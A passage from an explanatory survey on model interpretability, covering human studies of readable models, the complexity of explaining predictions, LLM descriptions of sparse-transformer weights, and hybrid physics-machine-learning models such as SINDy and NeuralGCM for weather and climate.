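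The size limit for weight-sparse models hasn't moved much. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as challenging. More efficient hardware operations alone wouldn't change this, because the circuits would still get larger as the models learned more. The ParityTransformer runs efficiently on existing chips and has already reached 1.3 billion parameters, but a list of its active features doesn't explain what the neurons do with them or how attention carries the results from one word to another.

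## Can people or machines still read a model with thousands of parts?

People can't read thousands of parts directly. In experiments, they coped well with a model that had two visible weights, but eight were too many. Computers can help by finding the few inputs that determine a single prediction, although this may take impossibly long for some kinds of model. So far, language models can describe only a minority of individual weights. Researchers have also found many readable neurons in ordinary networks, which weakens part of the case for designing models whose parts have built-in meanings.

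### Two visible weights or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices, nearly all with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. On ordinary apartments the predictions were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

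In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then moved on to twelve more. For each of these, people who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw two weights were clearly the best at guessing the prediction, and people who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none.

Visible weights also made it harder to notice a mistake. The model overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. On ordinary apartments, seeing a simple model didn't make people follow it more closely, although most would have done better by copying its predictions.

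The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, with nearly the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated each price before they saw the model, and the visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. People moved about as far with the simple visible model as with the opaque one.

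In the fourth experiment, warning people that an apartment was unusual also removed the harm. The harm therefore most likely came from information overload, with people too busy with the weights to notice that three bathrooms is strange for a one-bedroom apartment.

The participants were laypeople making quick estimates, and experts may get more out of the same weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, came up with the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much weight the model put on bathrooms. They write that an opaque model would have made this harder.

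### Longer rule sets and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how the size of a rule set affects the people who use it. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether it would still be right after one fact changed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for six experiments but analysed responses from only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

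The table shows how much extra time people who answered correctly needed for each addition. The rule sets had up to ten lines and up to five newly defined concepts.

| Addition | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more item in each rule's result | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Only the effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when each rule spelled out a concept's definition than when it used only the concept's name. Naming the concept makes the rules shorter, but readers then have to look up what the name means.

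None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so the participants probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. But questions about a changed fact were harder. In the experiment on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions, and people got more of them wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a readable model to predict the effects of an intervention.

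Ten lines are far fewer than the thousands of parts in current models. At one second per line, a thousand rules would take about 17 minutes to read. At six seconds per concept, the 33,732 named concepts in Steerling-8B would take 56 hours, and the 32 it can use at one position would take just over three minutes. These extrapolations are crude, because people understand "sports" more quickly than an invented concept, but they also get tired and forget what they read an hour ago.

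### The smallest reason for a prediction

A person may not have to read the whole model if a computer can find what matters for the prediction at hand. Suppose a controller turns on the cooling when

4 × hot + 2 × occupied + 2 × cheap + 1 × sunny ≥ 5

where each condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Today all four are true, so the score is 9 and the cooling runs.

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are. "Hot and occupied" is one because these two conditions alone score 6, but "hot" is not because it scores only 4 alone. A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any of its inputs would break the guarantee. "Hot and occupied" is minimal, but so is "occupied, cheap and sunny", which scores exactly 5, so a minimal reason is not always the smallest one.

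*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) describes a simple way to find a minimal reason. The program starts with all the inputs, tries dropping each one in turn, and keeps it only if the guarantee fails without it. If it tries dropping "hot" first, the other three conditions still score 5, so it drops "hot" and ends up with the longer reason. If it tries dropping "sunny" and then "cheap", it ends up with "hot and occupied".

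A single prediction can have a huge number of minimal reasons. If a rule requires any 10 of 20 conditions to be true, and all 20 are, then each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten is a minimal reason. Someone who sees only one of them may be misled about what the model depends on.

### Which questions are hard

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing models by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. In the table below, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The row about all predictions comes from Bassan and colleagues. All the results are for models with yes-or-no inputs.

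| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee this prediction? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason for it? | hard | easy | harder still |
| In how many cases would the prediction stay the same if only these inputs were fixed? | easy | hard | hard |
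| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles all predictions? | easy | hard | hard |

A program can rank a linear model's inputs by how much they support a given prediction, then select them in order, strongest first, until the prediction is certain. In the cooling example, it selects "hot" and then one of the conditions worth 2.

Checking a proposed reason for a decision tree's answer is easy. A program fixes the inputs named in the reason, visits the leaves that are still reachable, and sees whether they all give the same answer. Finding the smallest reason is harder, because the number of possible subsets of inputs doubles with every added input. With a neural network, even the check is hard, because there is no general shortcut for ruling out an exception among all the combinations of the remaining inputs.

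Counting is different because it depends on every combination. If only "hot" is fixed in the cooling example, seven of the eight combinations of the other conditions still turn on the cooling. An exact count is hard to compute for a large linear model, but Barceló and colleagues show that a program can approximate it efficiently. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this for neural networks.

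For questions about the whole model, part of the order reverses, and linear models become hard while trees become easy. In the cooling example, "sunny" can affect a decision only if some combination of the other conditions scores exactly 4, as "hot" does. For a model with hundreds of large weights, checking whether any combination reaches a given total is the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem. For trees, the whole-model question is easier because only one minimal set of inputs settles all predictions, and dropping inputs one by one, in any order, finds it.

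Even a computer may be unable to explain a model efficiently when each of its parts is readable. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove that questions about sufficient reasons are computationally hard for just two linear models that vote together. Several kinds of explanation are easy to compute for a vote among a few decision trees but hard for a vote among many, even if each tree is tiny.

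*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) found that additive models can be easy or hard to check, depending on their curves and inputs. To check whether some inputs guarantee a prediction, a program needs the highest and lowest points of the curves for all the other inputs. These are easy to find if every input has only a few possible values, or if the curves are splines, which consist of simple polynomials joined end to end. They are hard to find in neural additive models with continuous inputs, even though anyone can plot the curves, because a fairly small deep network can produce a curve with an enormous number of bends. A program could still test many points along each curve, which would probably be good enough for a smooth one.

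### What worst-case results mean in practice

A hardness result shows that some models of a given kind are hard to explain, but the models people train may be much easier. For example, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports smallest sufficient reasons for trees that recognise the handwritten digit 1, although finding such reasons is hard in general. Each reason is shown as a picture of a digit with the decisive pixels in red.

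Users can also settle for a minimal reason instead of the smallest. Finding one takes one check per input, or 784 checks for an image with 784 pixels. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) runs these checks with a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's behaviour. Each check may still be slow, and the guarantee covers only changes within a chosen distance of the original input.

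An explanation that is easy to compute can still be too long for a person to read. If 5,001 inputs with equal weights decide by majority, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason immediately, but that reason contains 2,501 inputs. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people, and they consider their use of worst-case analysis a limitation.

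Their theory gives some support to the view that larger networks are harder to explain. For networks with weights of limited precision, they prove that finding the smallest change to an input that reverses a prediction is harder with 36 layers than with 6. The proof assumes a conjecture about computational complexity, of a kind that is widely believed, and it concerns depth, not the number of parameters.

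Sufficient reasons also leave out how the model works. Each one lists the inputs that settle a single decision, but doesn't describe the gates, neurons or weights that connect those inputs to the decision.

### Language models that describe single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* uses a language model to interpret individual weights. The method sets one weight to zero and measures how much the transformer's predictions change at every position in a text. It then collects the passages that account for 90 percent of the change. The language model reads these passages and writes 100 short programs, each a guess about when the weight matters. One successful program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

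To score a program, the researchers run the model with the weight active only where the program answers yes, and then with the weight active only where it answers no. They calculate

recovery = 1 − (*L*_yes − *L*_normal) / (*L*_off − *L*_normal)

where *L*_normal is the ordinary loss, *L*_off the loss without the weight, and *L*_yes the loss with the weight active only in the "yes" places. The same formula with *L*_no gives the effect that the description misses. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If using it only in the "yes" places gives 2.001, the recovery is 90 percent. If using it only in the "no" places gives 2.009, the description misses 10 percent.

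A description passes if it recovers at least 75 percent of the effect and misses at most 25 percent. It also has to mark the weight as unimportant at half or more of the positions, because "this weight always matters" would otherwise recover the whole effect. A description that marked a random half of the positions as important would recover about 50 percent and fail.

With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit by luck. The researchers therefore write and select the descriptions on one slice of text and test them on other slices the language model hasn't seen. The strictest test uses ten unseen slices and requires a high average score that is reliably better than chance. They applied it to samples of nonzero weights from four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse code model, a sparse and an ordinary story model from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*,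 and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new slice | Passes on ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's summary reports that 12 to 31 percent of a sparse model's weights have a short valid description, which matches neither of the held-out columns. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 percent, which is the range for one new slice. The range from the strictest test, 10 to 15 percent, seems the safest to rely on. The sparse models do better on all of these measures, and their lead grows as the test gets harder.

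The scores are also more stable in the sparse models. About 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores between weights persists from one slice of text to another, compared with 47 percent in Pythia-70m. Much of what looks readable in Pythia therefore depends on which text the researchers used.

### The weights without a description

On the strictest test, 85 to 90 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no valid description. Some of these weights have effects too small to distinguish from random noise. Among the weights with a large effect, roughly a quarter pass the test.

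Other weights may have a clear role that the short programs can't express. For example, the programs check nearby word pieces and can't easily test whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the code model matters only inside an open string. When the programs could use only the current word piece, the best description of this weight scored −0.98, far below the required 0.75. When they could also look back eight pieces, it scored 0.83. Pass rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on the language model, with stronger models doing better. More expressive programs and stronger language models would therefore probably explain more weights.

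The rest may have no short description, as the pessimists would expect. We can't tell from the study how many weights are in this group. The researchers reasonably call their figures a lower bound on what the method could find, but that doesn't imply that most of the remaining weights are readable.

They also point out that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of weights in a sparse model have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, since about 99 percent of the code model's weights are zero and all of its behaviour comes from the others.

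A reader can learn from even a valid description only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Descriptions of individual weights can still correct a simpler account of a neuron. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 strongest. Some raise its activity on speech verbs, others lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and still others respond to punctuation. The label "speech verbs" is easy to remember but leaves out most of this. The 20 descriptions are more faithful, but a reader has to follow all of them instead of one, and some are too weak to pass the test.

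The work also grows with the model. At the same rate, a model with ten million nonzero weights would need a billion candidate programs. That may become affordable as language models get cheaper, but people would then have ten million descriptions and need another program to find the relevant ones. Nobody has yet shown that such a collection lets people, even with AI tools, predict what a model will do in a new situation.

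### Readable neurons in ordinary networks

Machines can also describe the parts of ordinary networks, so built-in semantics must offer something more. For a while, the evidence on ordinary networks was discouraging. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people understood units from nine image models. They showed people images that activated a unit strongly and others that didn't, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Larger models and datasets didn't make the units easier to understand, and the newest models were no more readable than the nearly ten-year-old GoogLeNet.

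This is weak evidence against reading ordinary networks, because readability that doesn't improve with scale could still be good enough. The test also covered only what activates a unit, so it would miss the meaning of a neuron like Shone and Dunlap's, which can be understood only alongside the word it promotes. The study doesn't rule out Cammarata's hypothesis that most neurons are understandable.

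In tests on whole tasks, Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 100 ordinary neurons was enough to control whether a language model matched a verb to its subject, as in "the keys are". Another task required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented separate steps, such as finding the state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by changing these neurons' activity.

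A hundred neurons are more than the dozen or so nodes in a typical sparse circuit, but the tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Unlike a sparse model, an ordinary model needs no special training, so its neurons are the obvious place to start for someone who wants to understand a particular behaviour of an existing model.

### Connections that mislead

To understand a model, a reader has to know how its neurons affect each other as well as what each one does. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic (2026) examined these connections in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to read, then calculated the direct connections between words, positions, features and outputs. This turned the 2.9 million parameters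 into about 331 million connections.

Many of these connections are side effects. All the units are connected through a hidden state of only 256 numbers, so creating a useful connection between two units also creates accidental ones between others. For example, the model can correctly complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with an "E", but the strongest direct connection from the word piece "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections usually outweigh this one, so it does little harm. But someone who tried to understand the model from its strongest connections would be misled.

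The researchers tried to remove such interference by ranking the connections by their effect on the output and deleting the weakest. Deleting 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15 percent are still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

A better ranking probably wouldn't help much, because close to half of the connections in a random sample improved the predictions at least slightly. The researchers estimate that about 2.4 percent of the connections, or 8 million, would be enough to keep 90 percent of the total benefit. They are more hopeful about finding different units, such as languages or parts of speech, that would need fewer connections.

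Clean neurons wouldn't solve this problem, since neurons also interact through a shared hidden state. Weight sparsity still has an advantage here. It limits the number of connections from the start, and 10 to 15 percent of the remaining connections pass the strictest test, compared with at most 1.5 percent in the ordinary models. However, the comparison covers only small models, and the sparse ones need much more compute.

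Concept layers have less of an advantage here. They name units in advance, which matters less if a machine can name ordinary neurons just as well. They also don't avoid interference. The directions of Steerling-8B's concepts overlap, so some connections between concepts and words could be as accidental as the one between "IN" and "utions". Deleting individual connections and measuring the change in loss, as the Anthropic researchers did, would show how many are accidental.

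## Models of physical systems that combine known equations with learned parts

Many physical systems have equations that people can read, so a model can keep these and learn only what they leave out. Such hybrid models have grown much larger than any set of rules a person could follow. NeuralGCM, Google's model of the atmosphere, tracks more than a million numbers, and its forecasts were among the most accurate available when it appeared in 2023. However, its learned part is an ordinary neural network, and weather models without any equations now also forecast very well. The equations seem to help most in conditions that the training data don't cover, but even there their benefit is limited.

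### A known equation plus a learned term

A hybrid model usually has the form

rate of change of *u* = *f*(*u*) + *N*(*u*)

where *u* is the state of the system, *f* the known equation and *N* a neural network. Rackauckas and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, use the term "universal differential equation" for any differential equation that consists wholly or partly of a learned function. The network can also replace part of a known equation. In *Modeling chaotic Lorenz ODE System using Scientific Machine Learning* (2024), it stands in for some terms of the Lorenz equations, a famous three-variable model of convection.

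A house, for example, loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The heat from sunlight, ovens and people is harder to write down, so a network could learn it:

rate of change of *T* = −*k*(*T* − *T*_out) + *N*(hour of the day)

To train this model, software starts from a measured temperature, computes the rate of change, multiplies it by the length of a time step and adds the result to the temperature. After 24 such steps, it compares the simulated temperatures with the measured ones. Every step is differentiable, so the software can pass the error back through all 24 and adjust both *k* and the network's weights.

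A person can read *k* as the rate at which the house loses heat, and can plot *N* as a single curve, as in an additive model. If *N* has many inputs, it is as hard to interpret as any other network, and *k* may lose its meaning too. Suppose *N* also takes both temperatures as inputs. Then *k* = 0.1 with *N* = 0 gives the same predictions as *k* = 0.2 with *N* = 0.1(*T* − *T*_out). Collecting more data wouldn't show which is right, so nobody can infer from *k* how well insulated the house is.

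Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, note that training estimates the known and learned parts together. They argue that the models are robust only if researchers also measure the uncertainty in both parts. Designers can also give the network fewer inputs or penalise large outputs, so that the equation accounts for as much of the system's behaviour as possible.

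### Choosing the equation from a library

SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) can produce a model that consists entirely of readable terms. The method, introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015), assumes that the rate of change is a sum of a few terms from a library of candidates, often polynomials:

rate of change of *x* = ξ₁ + ξ₂*x* + ξ₃*y* + ξ₄*x*² + ξ₅*xy* + …

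Software evaluates every candidate term at each measured time and fits the coefficients ξ to the measured rates of change. It then sets small coefficients to zero and refits the rest, repeating these two steps until only a few remain. The basic method therefore uses regression instead of gradient descent.

With *n* variables and polynomials up to degree *d*, the library has (*n* + *d*)! / (*n*! × *d*!) terms. For three variables and degree 5, this gives 56 terms. Each variable needs its own equation, so there are 168 coefficients to fit. The 2015 paper demonstrates the method on the Lorenz equations, in which only seven of these coefficients are nonzero.

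With 100 variables, even a library of polynomial terms that stops at degree 3 has 176,851 terms, so the 100 equations have about 17.7 million coefficients in total. The usual fitting methods need far more measurements than terms. At one measurement per minute, collecting one per term would take about four months.

The measurements also have to cover a wide enough range. If *x* stays between 0.9 and 1.1, then *x*³ and 3*x* − 2 never differ by more than about 0.03, so a little noise can make SINDy select the wrong one. According to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018), the method can identify the equations if the data include the right variables and the library is rich enough to express them. A user who doesn't already know the equations can't be sure that either condition holds.

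Noise is a particular problem for SINDy because it needs rates of change. Suppose a thermometer takes a reading every minute with a typical error of 0.1 degrees. The difference between consecutive readings has a typical error of 0.14 degrees, so the estimated rate has a typical error of 8.5 degrees per hour. If the house is warming by one degree per hour, the noise hides the warming.

*A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes several remedies. One is to fit the change over a longer period instead of the rate at each moment. Over an hour, the error in the thermometer example is still 0.14 degrees, but the house has warmed by one degree, so the error in the rate is 60 times smaller. But a long period can average away fast changes. Another remedy, called SR3, keeps two sets of coefficients, one that fits the data and one with few nonzero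 values, and penalises the difference between them.

For systems with many variables, *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) proposes compressing the data into a few new coordinates and learning these together with the equations. If three coordinates can summarise 100 variables, a library of polynomial terms up to degree 3 shrinks from 176,851 terms to 20. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adapts this idea to noisy data. But a neural network produces the new coordinates and they have no names, so even a short equation in them may be hard to interpret.

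SINDy also works better when some of the equations are already known. *Scalable Artificial Intelligence for Science* (2024), a review, describes experiments in which Rackauckas and colleagues first trained a hybrid model and then used sparse regression to turn its learned part into an equation. This recovered equations better than applying SINDy to the whole system. In the house example, SINDy would only need to find an equation for the extra heat, because the model already includes the loss through the walls.

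### Why gradients through long simulations explode

When a simulation takes many steps, the gradient is a product with one factor per step. If a small change grows by 10 percent at each step, then

1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 and 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴¹

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small changes grow exponentially on average, so the gradient does too. Metz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradients are Not All You Need* that such a gradient can be mathematically correct but useless for training. It describes how the loss responds to an extremely small change in a parameter, but training takes larger steps, after which the simulation follows a completely different course.

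Averaging gradients over many simulations doesn't necessarily help. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, explains that the spread of gradients from single runs can grow exponentially with run length, even when the average outcome responds only modestly to the parameters. If the gradients typically vary by 10,000 times the average slope, it takes 100 million independent runs to reduce the error in their average to the size of that slope.

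The spread of the gradients depends on more than the length of the simulation. The survey includes a test in which a simulated chain bounces off a wall. With only one wall, the chain bounces once and flies away, and the spread then stops growing however long the simulation runs.

A single sample can ruin a training update. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports on training a simulated humanoid robot to follow recorded movements with an older gradient method. Almost all the gradients looked normal until one was between 2 and 18 billion times the median. The usual safeguard scales down the whole batch when its gradient is too large, but here that would have reduced the other samples' contributions to almost nothing. The three training runs that the researchers monitored closely stopped after 326 to 8,361 updates.

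The simplest remedy is to train on short stretches of simulation. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, they grow less than sixfold in five days, but in 40 years they would double more than 7,000 times. Short stretches keep the gradient manageable, and a model trained on them can still run for much longer. However, this training is unlikely to correct errors that build up slowly. Researchers can also combine these gradients with estimates of the gradient that use only the outcomes of simulations. Those estimates don't explode in the same way, but they are usually noisier on smooth problems.

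### How NeuralGCM works

NeuralGCM is the main test of whether hybrid models work on a large and chaotic system. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) divides the atmosphere into a grid of columns with 32 levels each. The known part of the model solves the standard equations for large-scale air movement and heat, including the effects of gravity and the Earth's rotation. It tracks seven quantities: temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, liquid water, ice, and two that describe the wind. On the coarsest grid, with points 2.8 degrees (about 300 kilometres) apart, these quantities take up about 1.6 million numbers. The finest grid has points 0.7 degrees apart.

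The grid is too coarse to show single clouds or showers, so a neural network estimates their effects, as well as those of radiation. It calculates how fast each quantity in a column should change, one column at a time. The equations then calculate how air, heat and water move between columns. Every column uses the same network, so each snapshot of the coarsest grid provides about 8,000 examples. Using the network within columns and the equations between them is probably a large part of why the approach scales. SINDy, by comparison, would need more than a trillion terms to cover all pairs of 1.6 million variables.

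Researchers had built hybrid atmosphere models before, but they usually trained the neural network separately and then inserted it into the simulation, which often became unstable. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the whole simulation in differentiable code and trained the network inside it. They began with six-hour simulations and gradually extended them to as much as five days, or hundreds of steps. The gradual increase was critical because the untrained model could not make useful forecasts several days ahead.

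One version of NeuralGCM produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together show how uncertain the weather is. Its loss combines accuracy with a reward for spread:

loss = average error − half the average difference between forecasts

Suppose a model makes two forecasts for a day, 20 and 24 degrees, and the actual temperature is 21 degrees. The loss is the average error, which is 2, minus half the difference between the forecasts, which is also 2, so it is 0. Two identical forecasts of 22 degrees would have a loss of 1, even though their average error is smaller. A model therefore can't get the best score by always predicting the middle of the range.

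### Forecasts with and without equations

Kochkov and colleagues tested NeuralGCM on 732 forecasts for 2020, a year they had left out of the training data. For the first one to three days, the 0.7-degree version and GraphCast, a fully learned model from Google DeepMind, were the most accurate. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, NeuralGCM's ensemble version had lower errors than the ensemble of the European weather centre (ECMWF) for almost all variables and heights, although its grid was eight times coarser. The spread of its forecasts also matched their errors, as it should in a well-calibrated ensemble.

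The equations in NeuralGCM improved its forecasts in other ways besides reducing the average error. Its maps were sharper than GraphCast's, though blurrier than those of ECMWF's conventional model, and its winds kept a more realistic balance between the effects of pressure differences and the Earth's rotation than GraphCast's did. In tests on 2018 to 2022, after both models had trained on data up to 2017, GraphCast's errors grew in later years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear increase.

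Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) report in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* that a later version of NeuralGCM, trained directly on satellite measurements of rainfall, beat ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting precipitation several days ahead. NeuralGCM also takes little computing power to run. *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026) reports 1,000 NeuralGCM simulations of the two months around the fires.

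However, fully learned models have improved a lot since 2023. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says its forecasts can provide an extra day of warning. The company has since released *WeatherNext 3*, which makes new global forecasts every hour.

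Gavin (2026), a climate scientist who writes for the blog RealClimate, judges in *AI and climate modeling update* that the leading learned models do well on short-term measures and sometimes beat conventional models. Hybrid models, in contrast, have progressed more slowly than expected. Most climate models are written in Fortran, which is hard to connect to modern machine learning software, and learned components still break down or give nonsense results more often than conventional ones. Kochkov and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with learned models from 2022 and 2023, so their results don't show that equations still improve accuracy, and the hurricane forecasts suggest that a model can do very well without them.

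### Running for decades

NeuralGCM trains on periods of a few days, but its climate simulations run for years. Researchers supply the sea temperatures, and the model calculates the atmosphere above them. In the original tests, 35 of 37 two-year runs finished without breaking down, but only 22 of 37 forty-year runs did. Those 22 reproduced the observed global warming trend. A separate one-year run produced 83 tropical cyclones, close to the 86 in the historical data.

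Adding one simple physical constraint, a constant average surface air pressure, fixed most of the instability. This average depends on the total mass of the atmosphere, which barely changes. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) reports that all 37 runs from 1980 to 2023 finished with this constraint. Several fully learned models also run for decades, so stability doesn't require built-in equations.

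*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) raised sea temperatures everywhere by two and four degrees to see how models handle an unfamiliar climate. Physics-based models predict that the land will then warm more than the sea. Two of the eight participating AI models were versions of NeuralGCM. The high-resolution version came fairly close to the conventional model used for comparison, as did DLESyM, which is fully learned. Two other learned models warmed the land, but no more than the sea, and three implausibly cooled it.

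DLESyM's success is harder to interpret than NeuralGCM's because DLESyM fills in the land on its input map with sea temperatures from either side. In this test, it therefore also received the extra warmth over land, which may have made the task easier. Henn and colleagues doubt that the treatment of land explains all the differences between models.

According to Gavin, learned models fail because they rely on correlations that may not persist. For example, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a model learns to keep temperatures close to where they are. If the sea suddenly becomes four degrees warmer, the model may keep the air temperature about the same instead of raising it.

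NeuralGCM does better but still has problems with large changes. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) compared 36-year NeuralGCM runs with physics-based models. The table gives the average response per degree of sea warming.

| Response | Physics-based models, +4 degrees | NeuralGCM, +2 degrees | NeuralGCM, +4 degrees |
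|---|---|---|---|
| Air near the surface | 1.05 degrees | 0.97 degrees | 0.75 degrees |
| Precipitation | +3.4% | +4.2% | +4.1% |

NeuralGCM's surface warming is close to that of physics-based models when the sea warms by two degrees, but much too weak at four. Its errors in the pattern of winds are larger. As the sea warms, the southern jet stream moves towards the pole in the physics-based models but towards the equator in NeuralGCM.

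### Right trends for the wrong reasons

NeuralGCM also simulates too much cooling in the air far above the tropics when the sea warms. Chen and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of the training data. In recent decades, ozone loss and rising carbon dioxide have cooled the stratosphere while the sea has warmed. As *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes, NeuralGCM has no greenhouse gases among its inputs, so its network could only link the cooling to the sea. As with *k* in the house example, a flexible learned term can absorb an effect that has a different cause, and the equations around it don't prevent this.

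Fully learned models can go wrong in this way too. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, tested ACE2, which does receive carbon dioxide as an input. It reproduced the warming of the land since 1981, but the warming disappeared when they held carbon dioxide constant and let only the sea warm. Physics-based models still produce about two thirds of that warming in a similar test, since most of the warming over land comes from the sea. ACE2 had therefore learned to produce the trend from its carbon dioxide input instead of from the warming sea.

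Another learned model, cBottle, seemed to reproduce a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. The correlation between its simulated winds and the real ones was 0.98 during the training period and −0.1 over the next ten years. It had apparently memorised which winds went with which sea temperatures.

Baxter and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's warming over land was the most consistent with physics-based models, so its equations seem to make it more robust. But it shared some weaknesses with the learned models. Almost all of them cooled the stratosphere without any input that should cause cooling, and all of them underestimated changes in summer winds over Europe, as did physics-based models.

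The equations also make part of NeuralGCM easier to understand. They handle all movement of water between columns, so any other change in a column's water must come from evaporation or precipitation. The original network gave only the difference between the two. In the AIMIP version, a network estimates evaporation, and the software calculates precipitation from the balance. For example, if a column loses 2 millimetres more water to the surface than it gains from it, and evaporation is 3 millimetres, precipitation must be 5 millimetres. A researcher can check this budget at any point on the map, which is much harder in a model that predicts everything at once.

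But nobody can tell from the equations why NeuralGCM's network produced a certain amount of cloud or rain. One option is to replace the network with an equation discovered from data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in the climate model ICON-A. The equation improved agreement with observations, but researchers first had to readjust the older parts of the model to work with it. It also covers only one process, whereas NeuralGCM's network handles clouds, rain and radiation together.

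Ai2, an American research institute, announced in November 2026 that it would develop a successor to NeuralGCM, called NeuralGCM+, with funding from Google's charity. It plans to add an ocean, sea ice and more established physics, and says that reliable projections of the future have yet to be demonstrated. Using known equations for processes the network now handles should also make the model more transparent, but only if the network can't cancel the equations' effect without anyone noticing.

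### Training a controller through a model

Differentiable simulations can also train controllers. In differentiable predictive control, a neural network chooses the actions, a model predicts what they will do, and the loss adds up the costs over the following steps. For a house, this could be

loss = cost of power + penalty for uncomfortable temperatures

over the next 24 hours. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) describes how the gradient passes back through the simulated hours to the controller. A high temperature at 6 pm can therefore teach it to start cooling at noon, without any trial and error in a real house.

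The established alternative, model predictive control, solves a new optimisation problem before each action. To save time, engineers can solve all these problems in advance and store a simple linear rule for each set of situations. But the number of rules can grow rapidly with the number of limits on the system. Twenty limits, each of which may or may not matter at a given moment, allow up to about a million combinations. A neural controller doesn't store these rules, so engineers have no such rules to read. They can still read the objective and the limits, as well as the model of the house if it comes from physics.

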